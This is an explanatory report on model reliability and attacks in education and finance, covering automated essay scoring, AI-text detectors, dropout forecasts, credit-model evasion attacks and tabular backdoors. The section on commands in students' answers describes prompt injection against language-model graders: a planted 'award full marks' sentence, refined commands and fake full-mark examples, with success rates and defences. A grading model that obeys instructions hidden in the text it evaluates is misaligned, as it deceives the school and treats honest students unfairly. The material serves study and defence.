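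A hospital can sometimes tell deliberate poisoning from unintended bias by retraining the model without the data from one source, such as a single clinic or employee. If the gap in error rates between groups disappears only when one particular source is left out, that source deserves investigation, although honest labelling mistakes could have the same effect. The hospital should repeat the comparison with several random seeds, because retraining alone can change the errors in a small group. It also needs records of who contributed each image and when, without which it may never find out whether a biased model was poisoned.

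## Tests and field studies in education

In spring 2024 a learned model marked about seven million written answers in Texas state tests without human review, while people marked the answers for which its confidence was lowest. Published figures suggest that its confidence scores identified the harder answers fairly well. When a language model does the grading, a student can also write a command into an answer and often get a higher mark. Because most students are honest and most graduate, even fairly accurate detectors of AI writing can produce many false accusations, and even fairly accurate dropout forecasts can produce many false alarms.

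### Automated marks and human disagreement

Some grading engines learn from answers that people have already marked. They measure features of each answer, such as spelling errors and sentence variety, and fit a formula to reproduce the human marks. A language model can grade without such training. The school gives it the question, the marking scheme and the student's answer, and asks for a mark.

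Developers judge automated graders against human marks, but human markers often disagree. In Estonia, two examiners independently mark each upper secondary school-leaving essay, and a third reads it if their marks differ by more than 30%. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third examiner in 2024, up from 5.5% the year before. Of 96 appeals in 2024, 60% led to a higher mark, though students who appeal probably have better grounds than most.

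Agreement with one marker is an imperfect standard for judging an automated grader. Suppose two markers are each right on 90% of pass-or-fail answers and make mistakes independently. They would agree with each other on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect grader would agree with either marker on only 90%, so it would seem to be wrong on the other 10%. A grader that copied all of one marker's mistakes would agree with that marker on 100%. An automated grader trained on human marks may learn some of the markers' habits, such as generosity towards long essays, which would raise its measured agreement without making its marks more accurate.

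Karjus and colleagues compared marks from five language models with the average mark of two examiners on 781 trial-exam essays by ninth-grade students. The models' average error on a 27-point scale ranged from 2.66 points for GPT-4o to 4.24 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On 764 twelfth-grade essays, GPT-4.1 had an average error of 4.97 points and marked an average of 4.68 points higher than the examiners. Most of its error therefore came from lenient marking, which an exam board could largely correct after comparing a sample of its marks with human ones.

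Depending on the model, only 46% to 68% of the ninth-grade totals fell within the range of human scores, and only 36% of GPT-4.1's totals for the twelfth-grade essays did. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that the models always stayed within the range. The range was also generous. Its lower end was the sum of the lower mark in each of nine categories, and its upper end was the sum of the higher mark in each, so it could be wider than the gap between the examiners' totals.

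### Routing by confidence in Texas

Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, because an automated engine would mark every answer first.

The engine uses two models for each question. For essays, each model gives probabilities for the marks a human marker might award, and the engine combines them into probabilities for the total of two markers. Suppose one model gives an essay's ideas a 0.1 chance of 1 point, 0.7 of 2 points and 0.2 of 3 points, while the other gives 0.6 for 2 points and 0.4 for 3 points. The probability of a total of 4 is then

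0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46

A total of 5 has a probability of 0.40. The engine awards 4, the most probable total, but only just.

A separate formula turns the pattern of these outputs into a confidence figure:

P(engine's mark matches the final human mark) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

where the x's describe the two models' outputs, engineers fit the b's on answers kept out of training, and Φ converts the sum into a probability using the normal curve. The essay in the example would probably get a low figure. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence answers often lie on the border between two marks.

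The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the use of an automated scoring engine on 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts. If the engine's confidence in a mark is below the 10th percentile, it abstains and a person gives the final mark. People marked 28.2% of the answers: 16.4% because of low confidence, 9.6% as a random check, and 2.3% because of unusual features such as unfamiliar vocabulary. The low-confidence share was above 10% because the state retrained the engine on live answers during the testing period, and either version could flag an answer. The engine also gave about 10% of essays a zero without human review, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or copied most of their text from the test.

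The agency published these average rates of exact agreement for short answers, which were worth one or two points:

| Short answers | Two human markers | Engine and final human mark |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low-confidence answers | 78.9% | 72.5% |

The engine's agreement fell by about 15 percentage points on low-confidence answers and the human markers' by 6, so low confidence did indicate answers that were harder for the engine in particular. When two markers disagreed, an expert settled the final mark, which should then contain fewer mistakes than a single reading. The engine's apparent lead on the random sample therefore does not show that it marks better than people. Cambium Assessment, which built the engine, also carried out the evaluation.

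These figures also allow a rough estimate of the remaining disagreements. About 18% of the short answers outside the random sample had low confidence. If the random sample had the same share of low-confidence answers, a person would have given a different mark to roughly 10% of the answers that the engine marked alone, or about 450,000 of 4.7 million. Not all of these are the engine's mistakes, since two people also disagreed on 15% of answers.

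Marks for essays were less certain. On the scale of 0 to 6 for ideas, the engine matched the final human mark exactly on 49% to 59% of essays in the random sample, depending on the grade, and was at least two points off on 7% to 13%. In the low-confidence group, it was at least two points off on 10% to 29%. Texas judged these marks mainly by quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones:

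κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O_ij / Σ (i − j)² E_ij

where O_ij is the share of essays that got mark i from one marker and j from the other, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The engine's kappa for ideas was between 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement. A school that saw only this figure might not realise that about half the marks differed from the human ones.

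The percentile threshold also sends people some answers they hardly need to check. For one ninth-grade question, the engine agreed with people on 95.1% of the 75,321 answers it flagged for low confidence. For one fourth-grade question, it flagged a similar share of answers, even though it agreed with people on only 72.4% of the random sample. A threshold based on the estimated chance of agreement would move some of the reviewers' time to the fourth-grade question. The benefit might be modest, because two people agreed on only 67.9% of answers to that question.

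The random sample showed no large differences between groups of students. On two-point questions, the engine's agreement with human markers ranged from 78.1% for white students to 78.8% for Black students, and was 78.4% for students still learning English. These agreement rates would not reveal a bias that the engine shared with the human markers.

School districts can ask for a person to mark an answer again, for a fee that the state waives if the mark changes. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that scores rose on about one-third of the thousands of tests rescored. That figure cannot be applied to all students unless the district chose the tests at random, and the fee gives a district reason to choose the tests most likely to gain. A person would also change some marks when rescoring answers first marked by another person.

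### Commands in students' answers

Language models that grade are vulnerable to prompt injection because they read the student's answer and the school's instructions as a single text. Karjus and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to each of 100 ninth-grade essays, telling the grader to award full marks. They used GPT-4.1 with no protection. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The model marked each of the nine categories separately, so it processed the command nine times per essay. The researchers describe this as a small investigation, and it covers only one model, from April 2025.

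Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, ran a larger test with five models. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. The student in their scenario does not know the question in advance, the marking scheme or the model, and has to use the same added text for every question. They tried three ways to write it:

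- Hand-written commands told the grader, for example, that the marking scheme had changed.
- For automatically refined commands, another language model proposed a text, saw how it changed the marks on practice questions, and tried to improve it.
- False examples showed the grader 32 other answers with full marks and invented reasons for them, so that it would copy the leniency.

Across all models and subjects, 56.9% of the attacks raised the mark. The false examples worked best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted both kinds of command in more than 90% of cases but was still vulnerable to the false examples. The automatically refined commands worked less well than the hand-written ones, probably because the attacker cannot learn from a mark alone why an attempt failed.

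The 56.9% figure includes any increase in marks, however small. Language models can give the same answer slightly different marks on different runs, so some marks might have risen without an attack, though the researchers reduced this problem by averaging five runs. The false examples would also be less practical in a real exam than a one-sentence command, because 32 marked answers take up a lot of space and a word limit or a quick look by a teacher would catch them.

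The researchers then tested two defences. One was a warning in the grader's instructions to ignore commands in the answer. The other was PIGuard, a separate model that screens answers for prompt injection before grading. The table gives the share of attacks that still raised the mark.

| Grader | Hand-written commands, warning | Hand-written commands, PIGuard | False examples, warning | False examples, PIGuard |
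|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

PIGuard was much more effective than the warning, but the warning had the advantage of changing ordinary marks by less than 1%. The PIGuard results assume that a school can restore the original mark whenever it detects an attack, either by removing the added text or by having a person grade the answer. Results for one screening model do not apply to another. A second screening model detected 95.8% of the hand-written commands but only 6.5% of the refined ones and 3.3% of the false examples.

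An earlier paper, *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), considered attacks that change marks without making the grader look inaccurate. It tested seven open models with a role-play command and with strings of text optimised word by word. The command succeeded more often, but the strings were harder to notice. Only one of the paper's five datasets contains answers written by students. Optimising the strings requires access to the model's internal calculations, which a student sitting an exam would not have.

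The paper combines success and concealment in one score. With r as the grader's accuracy after the attack divided by its accuracy before, capped at 0.99, the score is

√(success rate) × 1 / (π√(r(1 − r)))

The second factor is meant to give higher scores to attacks that leave accuracy unchanged. It is 3.20 for r = 0.99, but 1.06 for both r = 0.90 and r = 0.10. Two equally successful attacks would therefore get the same score even if one reduced accuracy by a tenth and the other by nine-tenths.

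Li, Filippov and colleagues criticise *GradingAttack* for measuring success only by the fall in grading accuracy, when a student wants a higher mark. The criticism seems partly unfair, because *GradingAttack* does aim at a chosen result and tries to keep accuracy high. But they are right that accuracy is a poor measure of whether a student gets what they want, because it also falls when a grader marks correct answers wrong.

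### Confidence in a manipulated mark

None of these three studies was designed to test whether low confidence would flag the manipulated answers. It might not, because a model that fully obeys a command to award full marks would probably do so every time, and repeated sampling would then give a confidence near 1. An attack that works only sometimes would produce varying marks and might trigger a review. Ledda and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose uncertainty rose until the answer changed and then fell. The model's stated confidence might be no more reliable, since the same added text could include an instruction to report high confidence.

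The explanation that a grader writes with its mark may be a more useful warning. Li, Filippov and colleagues noticed that after a successful attack, these explanations often mentioned the student's new instructions. A school could also compare the language model's mark with one from an engine that only measures features of the text and does not follow instructions. A large gap between the two would be suspicious. The Texas engine predicts human marks from features of writing and meaning, so these attacks would probably not work on it in the same way, though students could find other ways to exploit it.

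Random checks do not depend on the model's confidence. If people read a random 10% of answers, they will probably miss a single student's command. But if 30 students copy the same command from the internet, the chance that a person sees at least one copy is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%.

### Detectors of AI writing

Students can also have a language model write the whole essay. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays in Estonian for the twelfth-grade exam and then grade them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 marks, but gave real students an average of 18.2. The comparison is biased towards the model's essays, because the model had the marking criteria and may score its own style higher, but the result helps explain why schools want to detect AI writing.

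Many detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Their mistakes matter a great deal, since a student may have no way to prove that she wrote her own essay. If a detector flags a share s of AI essays and a share f of honest ones, and a share p of all essays come from AI, then

share of flagged essays that are honest = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + sp)

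Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, and uses a detector that flags 80% of AI essays and 1% of honest ones. The detector flags 800 AI essays and 90 honest ones, so about 10% of the flagged essays are honest. If only 200 essays are written by AI, it flags 160 of them and 98 honest ones, so 38% of the flagged essays are honest. If the detector's mistakes are independent, an honest student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of having at least one flagged.

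Real detectors have had higher error rates than this. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and it withdrew the tool later that year. In a set of 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them written by AI, the detector would have flagged 260 of the AI essays and 810 of the human-written ones.

The mistakes can also fall mainly on one group. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-grade students. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. The sample was small and newer detectors may do better,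 but a university should ask a vendor for error rates on students like its own.

Detectors are also easy to evade. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, used a second model to reword AI text without changing its meaning much. Rewording reduced the share of AI text that one detector, DetectGPT, caught from 70.3% to 4.6%, with the false-positive rate held at 1%. They propose that the company running a language model store all the text the model generates and search it for passages similar to the text being checked. This caught 80% to 97% of the reworded text in their tests, but it would not help if the student used a model whose owner didn't store its output.

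There is also a mathematical limit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, prove that for any detector

area under the curve ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the distributions of human and AI text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At a distance of 0.2, the area under the curve cannot exceed 0.68, and a detector that flags 1% of honest essays can catch at most 21% of AI ones. Nobody knows the true distance for student essays. It should be larger for long texts, which give a detector more evidence, and smaller when students edit what the model wrote.

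### Forecasts of dropping out

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each student's chance of graduating from high school on time, so that schools can help those at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data and found that it ranked students accurately by risk. *False Alarm*, an investigation by The Markup (2023), found that when the system predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong almost three-quarters of the time.

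Both findings can be true, because most students graduate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 students will not graduate on time, and a model flags 60 of them and 162 of the other 900. The model ranks students fairly well, since it flags 60% of those who will not graduate on time and only 18% of the rest. Yet 162 of its 222 alarms, or 73%, are false. A false alarm may do little harm if it brings a student extra tutoring, but it could do more if teachers start to expect less of her.

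Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the system helped by comparing students whose scores were just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label. These students were otherwise very similar, so a difference in graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect. They estimated that the system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no benefit. A forecast can only help students if the school acts on it and the support it gives them works, and better accuracy does not ensure either.

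In Wisconsin, a student's school and district already reveal much of the risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could therefore target help as efficiently with this kind of information alone as with highly accurate forecasts for individual students. This is less likely to hold where students in the same school face very different risks. In a state like Wisconsin, extra money would probably do more good if spent on tutors and counsellors in the schools with the most dropouts than on a more accurate model.

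## Tests and field studies in finance

Lenders have the least data on the people they refuse, so a credit model's accuracy on past loans usually overstates its accuracy across all applicants. Criminals change their behaviour when a bank blocks them, which makes an attack on a fraud detection model hard to tell from ordinary distribution shift. In laboratory tests, attacks that altered only a few details of a loan application made models miss many more defaults, and a backdoor in financial records worked almost every time. There is much less evidence of such attacks on real banks.

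### Outcomes a lender never sees

A lender only finds out whether an applicant repays if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples from medical testing, hiring, child welfare and financial auditing.

Suppose a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants, and its model misjudges 5% of the people it accepts and 25% of those it refuses. The error rate for all applicants is 13%, but the lender can measure only the 5%. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that tests on accepted loans overstate accuracy because those applications looked least risky. For the same reason, a conformal guarantee calibrated on past loans does not extend to the people the lender refused.

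The reason for a refusal also matters. Let a be 1 if the lender grants a loan and 0 if not, x the applicant's recorded details, and y whether she would default. If the lender decides only from the recorded details, then

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x)

If a lender decides using only the details in its data, then among applicants with the same details, those it accepts and those it refuses would default equally often. This can fail when a loan officer overrules the model because of something the data omit, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt. Suppose an officer refuses half the applicants with a certain profile for that reason. Of the accepted half, 10% default, while 40% of the refused half would have. A model trained on the accepted loans learns a risk of 10% for this profile, but the true average is 25%. If the lender later drops the manual check, its losses on this group will be much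 higher than the model predicts.

One remedy is to give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the refused applicants, just as a hospital can reweight its data for a known change in its mix of patients. This does not help with types of applicants the lender has never accepted, because it has no loans to them to reweight.

Another remedy is reject inference, in which the lender guesses the missing outcomes. In a simple version, a model trained on accepted loans labels the refused applicants, and the lender trains a new model on both groups. Any mistakes in the guessed labels affect the new model. In a more cautious version, the lender assumes that refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, but has to guess how much riskier.

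Kozodoi and colleagues could test these remedies unusually well because their data from a micro-lending business included loans approved at random. They designed a form of reject inference that labels only some of the refused applicants. It outperformed the alternatives, but they conclude that reject inference can improve a model only modestly.

A better evaluation method helped more. It uses prior knowledge to estimate how likely each refused applicant is to default, then repeatedly draws possible outcomes and measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together. The results suggest that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by using this method to decide what share of applicants to accept.

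Approving a random sample of applicants who would otherwise be refused shows directly whether they would repay, but it costs money. If 30% of them default and each default costs $1,000, then 500 such loans would lose $150,000, less the interest from those who repay. A micro-lender might accept that loss, but a mortgage lender probably could not.

### Fraudsters who respond to the model

A card thief can learn about a fraud model much faster than a borrower can learn about a credit model. Suppose a bank blocks foreign payments above a secret limit between $0 and $1,000. A thief who tries $500 learns which half of the range contains the limit, and can then try the middle of that half. After seven payments, the remaining range is less than $8 wide. The thief only needs to see whether each payment goes through, and doesn't need access to the model.

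If the limit is $500, thieves might switch to payments of $490, and the share of fraud that the model catches might fall from 80% to 50%. The same fall could happen because customers started shopping differently or a new payment app changed how the bank records purchases. The bank can't tell the cause from the catch rate alone, but its response should depend on the cause. Retraining on recent payments may be enough after an ordinary shift, but after an attack, the thieves will probably look for another way around the model.

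A cluster of fraud just below the limit would suggest an attack, especially if honest payments had not changed. But fraud models have selective labels too, because a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. To find out, it could let through a small random sample of suspicious payments for low amounts, though this would allow some extra fraud.

### Four attacks on loan applications

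Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested evasion attacks on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. They trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), a neural network, and a transformer adapted to tables. The attacker could change only an applicant's stated income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of card limit used, loan purpose and postcode. There were four attacks:

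- The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) moves each number by a fixed amount in the direction that makes repayment look more likely.
- Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that turns a prediction of default into one of repayment.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets some numbers to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using the model.

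FGSM can be written as

x′ = x − ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

where L is the model's error if the right answer were "repaid", and ε is the size of the change. PGD must also stay within ε of the original. Niewzwaag and colleagues set ε at a tenth of each feature's range. If incomes ranged from zero to $250,000, an applicant could add $25,000, which is a large lie for someone on the dataset's median income of $64,000.

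The defence was mixed training, in which 80% of the examples were ordinary and 20% were altered by a combination of the attacks. The table gives the area under the curve.

| Model | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| Logistic regression | Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |
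| Neural network | Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| Neural network | Mixed | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| Transformer | Mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

With ordinary training, the attacks reduced the area under the curve by only 0.02 to 0.05, but they could sharply increase the number of missed defaults. The transformer caught 75.9% of defaults without an attack and 50.5% under the DeepFool attack. About a fifth of the loans defaulted, so in a group of 1,000 loans with 200 defaults, it would catch about 150 defaults without the attack and 100 with it. A second set of results in the paper's appendix gives 60.2% under DeepFool, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

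DeepFool made the logistic regression miss more defaults than FGSM did but reduced the area under the curve less, probably because DeepFool stops soon after an application crosses the boundary. The model would approve such an application with low confidence, so a lender that abstains near the cut-off might still send it to a loan officer. FGSM does not stop at the boundary, so the model could approve some of its applications with more confidence. The experiment did not include abstention.

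### Why some scores rose under attack

After mixed training, the transformer separated good loans from bad ones better under FGSM and PGD than without an attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift the numbers by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift.

The results also suggest that the attacks altered only loans that later defaulted. Each trained model correctly classified the same share of repaid loans before and after FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. A sign of tampering was therefore also a sign of default. At a real lender, some people who would repay also exaggerate their income, so the same sign would be less informative. The score of 0.979 is not good evidence that false applications will make a lender's model more accurate.

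DeepFool is probably a better test of the defence, because its changes are smaller and vary between applicants. Mixed training raised the share of defaults that the transformer caught under DeepFool from 50.5% to 75.6%, about the same as without an attack.

Models trained on only FGSM or only PGD attacks scored between 0.852 and 0.861 against noise, no better than models with ordinary training. Training on noise did not protect models against FGSM or PGD. Training on a mix of attacks therefore seems sensible for a lender that does not know which attack to expect.

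The effect of these defences on ordinary applications depends on the measure. Training on FGSM raised the transformer's accuracy on these applications from 82.4% to 84.6%, but reduced the share of defaults it caught from 75.9% to 68.4%. The transformer predicted default less often, which improves accuracy when four in five borrowers repay. Mixed training reduced the share of defaults the neural network caught from 77.3% to 71.9%. The area under the curve hardly changed, so a lender might be able to catch most of the additional missed defaults by moving its cut-off.

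Niewzwaag and colleagues did not report calibration, so the attacks' effect on it is unknown. The ordinary models predicted default for about 28% of loans, but only about 20% defaulted. Training gave defaults extra weight, so the estimated risks would need recalibrating, like CURA's estimates for hospital patients.

The dataset contains only loans that people received, so it omits applicants whom Lending Club refused, who may have had the strongest reason to lie. The models also used Lending Club's own risk grade and interest rate, which the attacks could not change. In practice, a false income might have improved those too, so the experiment may understate the damage. Repeating the experiment on loans from Prosper, a similar marketplace, produced the same general pattern but much lower scores overall.

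### Applications that could exist

An altered loan application, unlike an altered photograph, has to obey rules. Some details, such as date of birth, cannot change. Others must take a valid value, such as a whole number of dependants. Details must also agree with each other. For example, an applicant with an income of $60,000 and debt payments of $1,000 a month has a debt-to-income ratio of 20%. If she claims an income of $80,000, the ratio on the form must fall to 15%, or the lender can detect the error by recalculating it.

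An experiment that ignores such rules may count an attack as successful even though a simple check would stop it. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers with 61 attacks on models that use tables of records. Only five papers focused on finance.

| What the researchers took into account | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
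| Whether the attack fools the model | 53 |
| Any limit on which changes are possible | 44 |
| Each value must be valid | 38 |
| Some features cannot change | 33 |
| Features must agree with each other | 28 |
| All three of these rules | 13 |
| Whether the attack works against a defence | 19 |
| Whether the altered record looks plausible | 11 |
| Whether the record keeps its true label | 6 |

The Lending Club experiment left fixed features unchanged and kept categories valid, but it apparently treated income and the debt-to-income ratio as separate numbers, so some of the altered applications may have been inconsistent. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are stylised and leave out the checks a real lender would make.

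A lender can use constraints to identify checks that might catch a careless attacker, but constraints do not make a model safe, because some attacks search only among valid records. An attack's success rate is a poor guide to financial harm, since wrongly approving a hundred $1,000 loans may cost less than wrongly approving one $500,000 mortgage. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out one credit-scoring attack, CoEvA2, because its designers measured the money the bank lost.

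### False statements and real changes

Only six papers considered whether an altered record keeps its true label. This matters in lending because applicants can change their circumstances as well as lie about them. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of default for a woman who has used 90% of her card limit, and 12% for someone who has used 30%. She could obtain the lower estimate in three ways:

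- She could falsely state that she has used 30%. Her risk stays at 20%, and the lender could detect the lie by checking her credit file.
- She could pay off part of the card from her salary and spend less from then on. Her risk may really fall to 12%, and the lender should welcome the change.
- She could borrow from her brother, pay off part of the card, and run the balance up again after getting the loan. The form is accurate, but her risk may still be about 20%.

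The lender can catch the false statement by verifying it, but verification won't catch the temporary repayment. The lender could look at her balance over several months instead of one day, but it would then also take longer to recognize a real improvement.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack has to leave the true label unchanged. Kireev and colleagues, cited by Dyrmishi and colleagues, argue that it does not, because a threat is real whenever an attacker achieves her aim with a feasible record. This seems right for card fraud, where the payment is fraudulent however the thief disguises it. In lending, their view would treat a borrower as an attacker if she reduced her debts to qualify for a loan. A lender that trained its model to ignore such changes would lose useful information about her ability to repay.

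### Backdoors in tables of records

In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in models trained on tabular data. One of the two financial datasets had 284,807 card payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and the other had 11,162 records from a bank's marketing campaign.

Categories such as occupation are hard to use in a trigger because an attacker cannot change "teacher" slightly. Tajalli and colleagues first convert each category into a number based on how common it is:

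r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

where c is the number of records in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. If 1,001 customers are managers and 501 are teachers, managers get 0 and teachers get 0.5. The attacker then uses a model of her own to find a set of small changes that pushes records towards the chosen answer while keeping their values common. She applies these changes to a few training records, relabels them, and converts the numbers back into categories. Anyone who trains a model on the data may then learn the backdoor.

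The table gives the share of records with the trigger that received the attacker's chosen answer, which was "fraud" for card payments. In each test, the attacker had altered 2% of the training records.

| Test | Card payments | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of model | 95.2–100.0% | 88.2–100.0% |
| Google's AutoML service | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Attacker has only 10% of the data | 99.4–99.9% | 52.4–82.7% |
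| After pruning, FT-Transformer | 0.2% | 23.3% |
| After pruning, Saint | 91.5% | 100.0% |

Pruning removes parts of a network that seem unnecessary and then retrains the rest. It disabled the backdoor in card payments for one type of transformer but left it largely intact in another. Two methods for detecting backdoors found none. Isolation Forest, a common program for finding unusual records, identified none of the 520 poisoned records in a set of census data. Accuracy on ordinary records usually changed little, and Google's service gave no warning.

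The attack on card payments may be easier to notice than these results suggest. Relabelling 2% of payments as fraud would make fraud labels about eleven times as common, so a bank could detect the poisoning by counting them. An attack that makes fraud look legitimate would not cause this increase. Tajalli and colleagues report success rates of around 99.9% for this attack too, but if they added the trigger to payments of all kinds, a model that ignored it would have scored about 99.8%.

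A fraudster would also have to make a real payment that carries the trigger. Most columns in the card dataset are anonymised mathematical combinations of the original fields, so it is unclear what such a payment would look like. The poisoning also altered features that people cannot change, such as recorded race in the census data.

Banks often retrain fraud models, which might weaken a backdoor. To test this, Tajalli and colleagues changed the distribution of a quarter of the columns in two non-financial datasets, updated a quarter of the training records to match, and retrained. The backdoor's success rate fell to 19% and 24% for one type of model, but stayed at 99% and 92% for another. Retraining is therefore an unreliable defence, especially if the bank keeps the poisoned records.

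### What banks and suppliers keep private

Outsiders know little about how these models perform in use. Research so rarely includes loans approved at random that Kozodoi and colleagues name only a few earlier papers with similar data, all by Banasik and Crook. Google does not publish the details of its AutoML service's defences, so Tajalli and colleagues could test only whether their attack succeeded. Banks also have a good reason not to describe how someone defeated their fraud models, because doing so could help others commit fraud.

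A failure could spread from one bank to many if they depend on the same suppliers. Tajalli and colleagues write that almost every company uses the machine-learning services of Google, Amazon or Microsoft. This is probably an exaggeration, but if ten banks trained models on the same poisoned data with the same service, the service's checks could miss the poisoning in all ten cases. Central banks and other supervisors can use surveys to count how many firms share a supplier, but these surveys, like adverse-event reports in medicine, can include only the attacks that somebody noticed.

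Ordinary deception takes much less skill than the attacks in these experiments. An applicant can overstate her income without knowing anything about the model, while the FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks run by Niewzwaag and colleagues require the model's gradients, which a borrower would not normally have. Their paper cites field research on misreporting by borrowers at a Chinese online lender, but neither it nor the paper by Tajalli and colleagues documents a gradient-based attack on a working bank. Such an attack could have gone unnoticed, since a false income looks the same on a form whether the applicant guessed it or calculated it.

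For most lenders, checking stated incomes and recalculating ratios is a better first step than adversarial training, because these checks catch some false applications however the applicant produced them. They would not stop a backdoor, so lenders also have to control who can add or relabel training records.

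## Trials with people who are shown a model's uncertainty

A warning that a model is uncertain prevents harm only if it leads the doctor or loan officer who sees it to make a better decision. In experiments, confidence scores often changed how much people trusted a model without making their decisions more accurate. Lists of possible answers helped with some tasks but not others. Physicians often followed wrong advice from a model, even after training in how to evaluate AI output.

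### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it with two rates: how often people switch to the model's answer when they were initially wrong and the model was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were initially right and the model was wrong. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

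Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis differs from the model's in 100 cases. The model is right in 60 of them and the doctor in the other 40.

| How the doctor treats the advice | Right advice followed (of 60) | Wrong advice rejected (of 40) | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows half of it, regardless of quality | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Follows 80% of it, regardless of quality | 48 | 8 | 56 |
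| Follows 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 48 | 32 | 80 |

If the doctor simply trusts the model more, her accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, but she gives up 12 more diagnoses that she had right. A hospital that measured only accuracy would miss those lost diagnoses. A confidence score is useful if it helps her tell right advice from wrong, as in the last row.

### Confidence scores

In an early experiment at IBM Research, people predicted other people's incomes with a model's help. VentureBeat reported that showing the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's actual reliability, but did not make their predictions more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a likely reason. People also struggled with the cases where the model had low confidence, so knowing that it might be wrong did not help them find the right answer.

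Confidence scores have worked better in some other settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 medical study in which AI advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. In the 2026 paper's own question-answering experiment, the model's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

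In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the model was more certain. The type of explanation did not affect their confidence.

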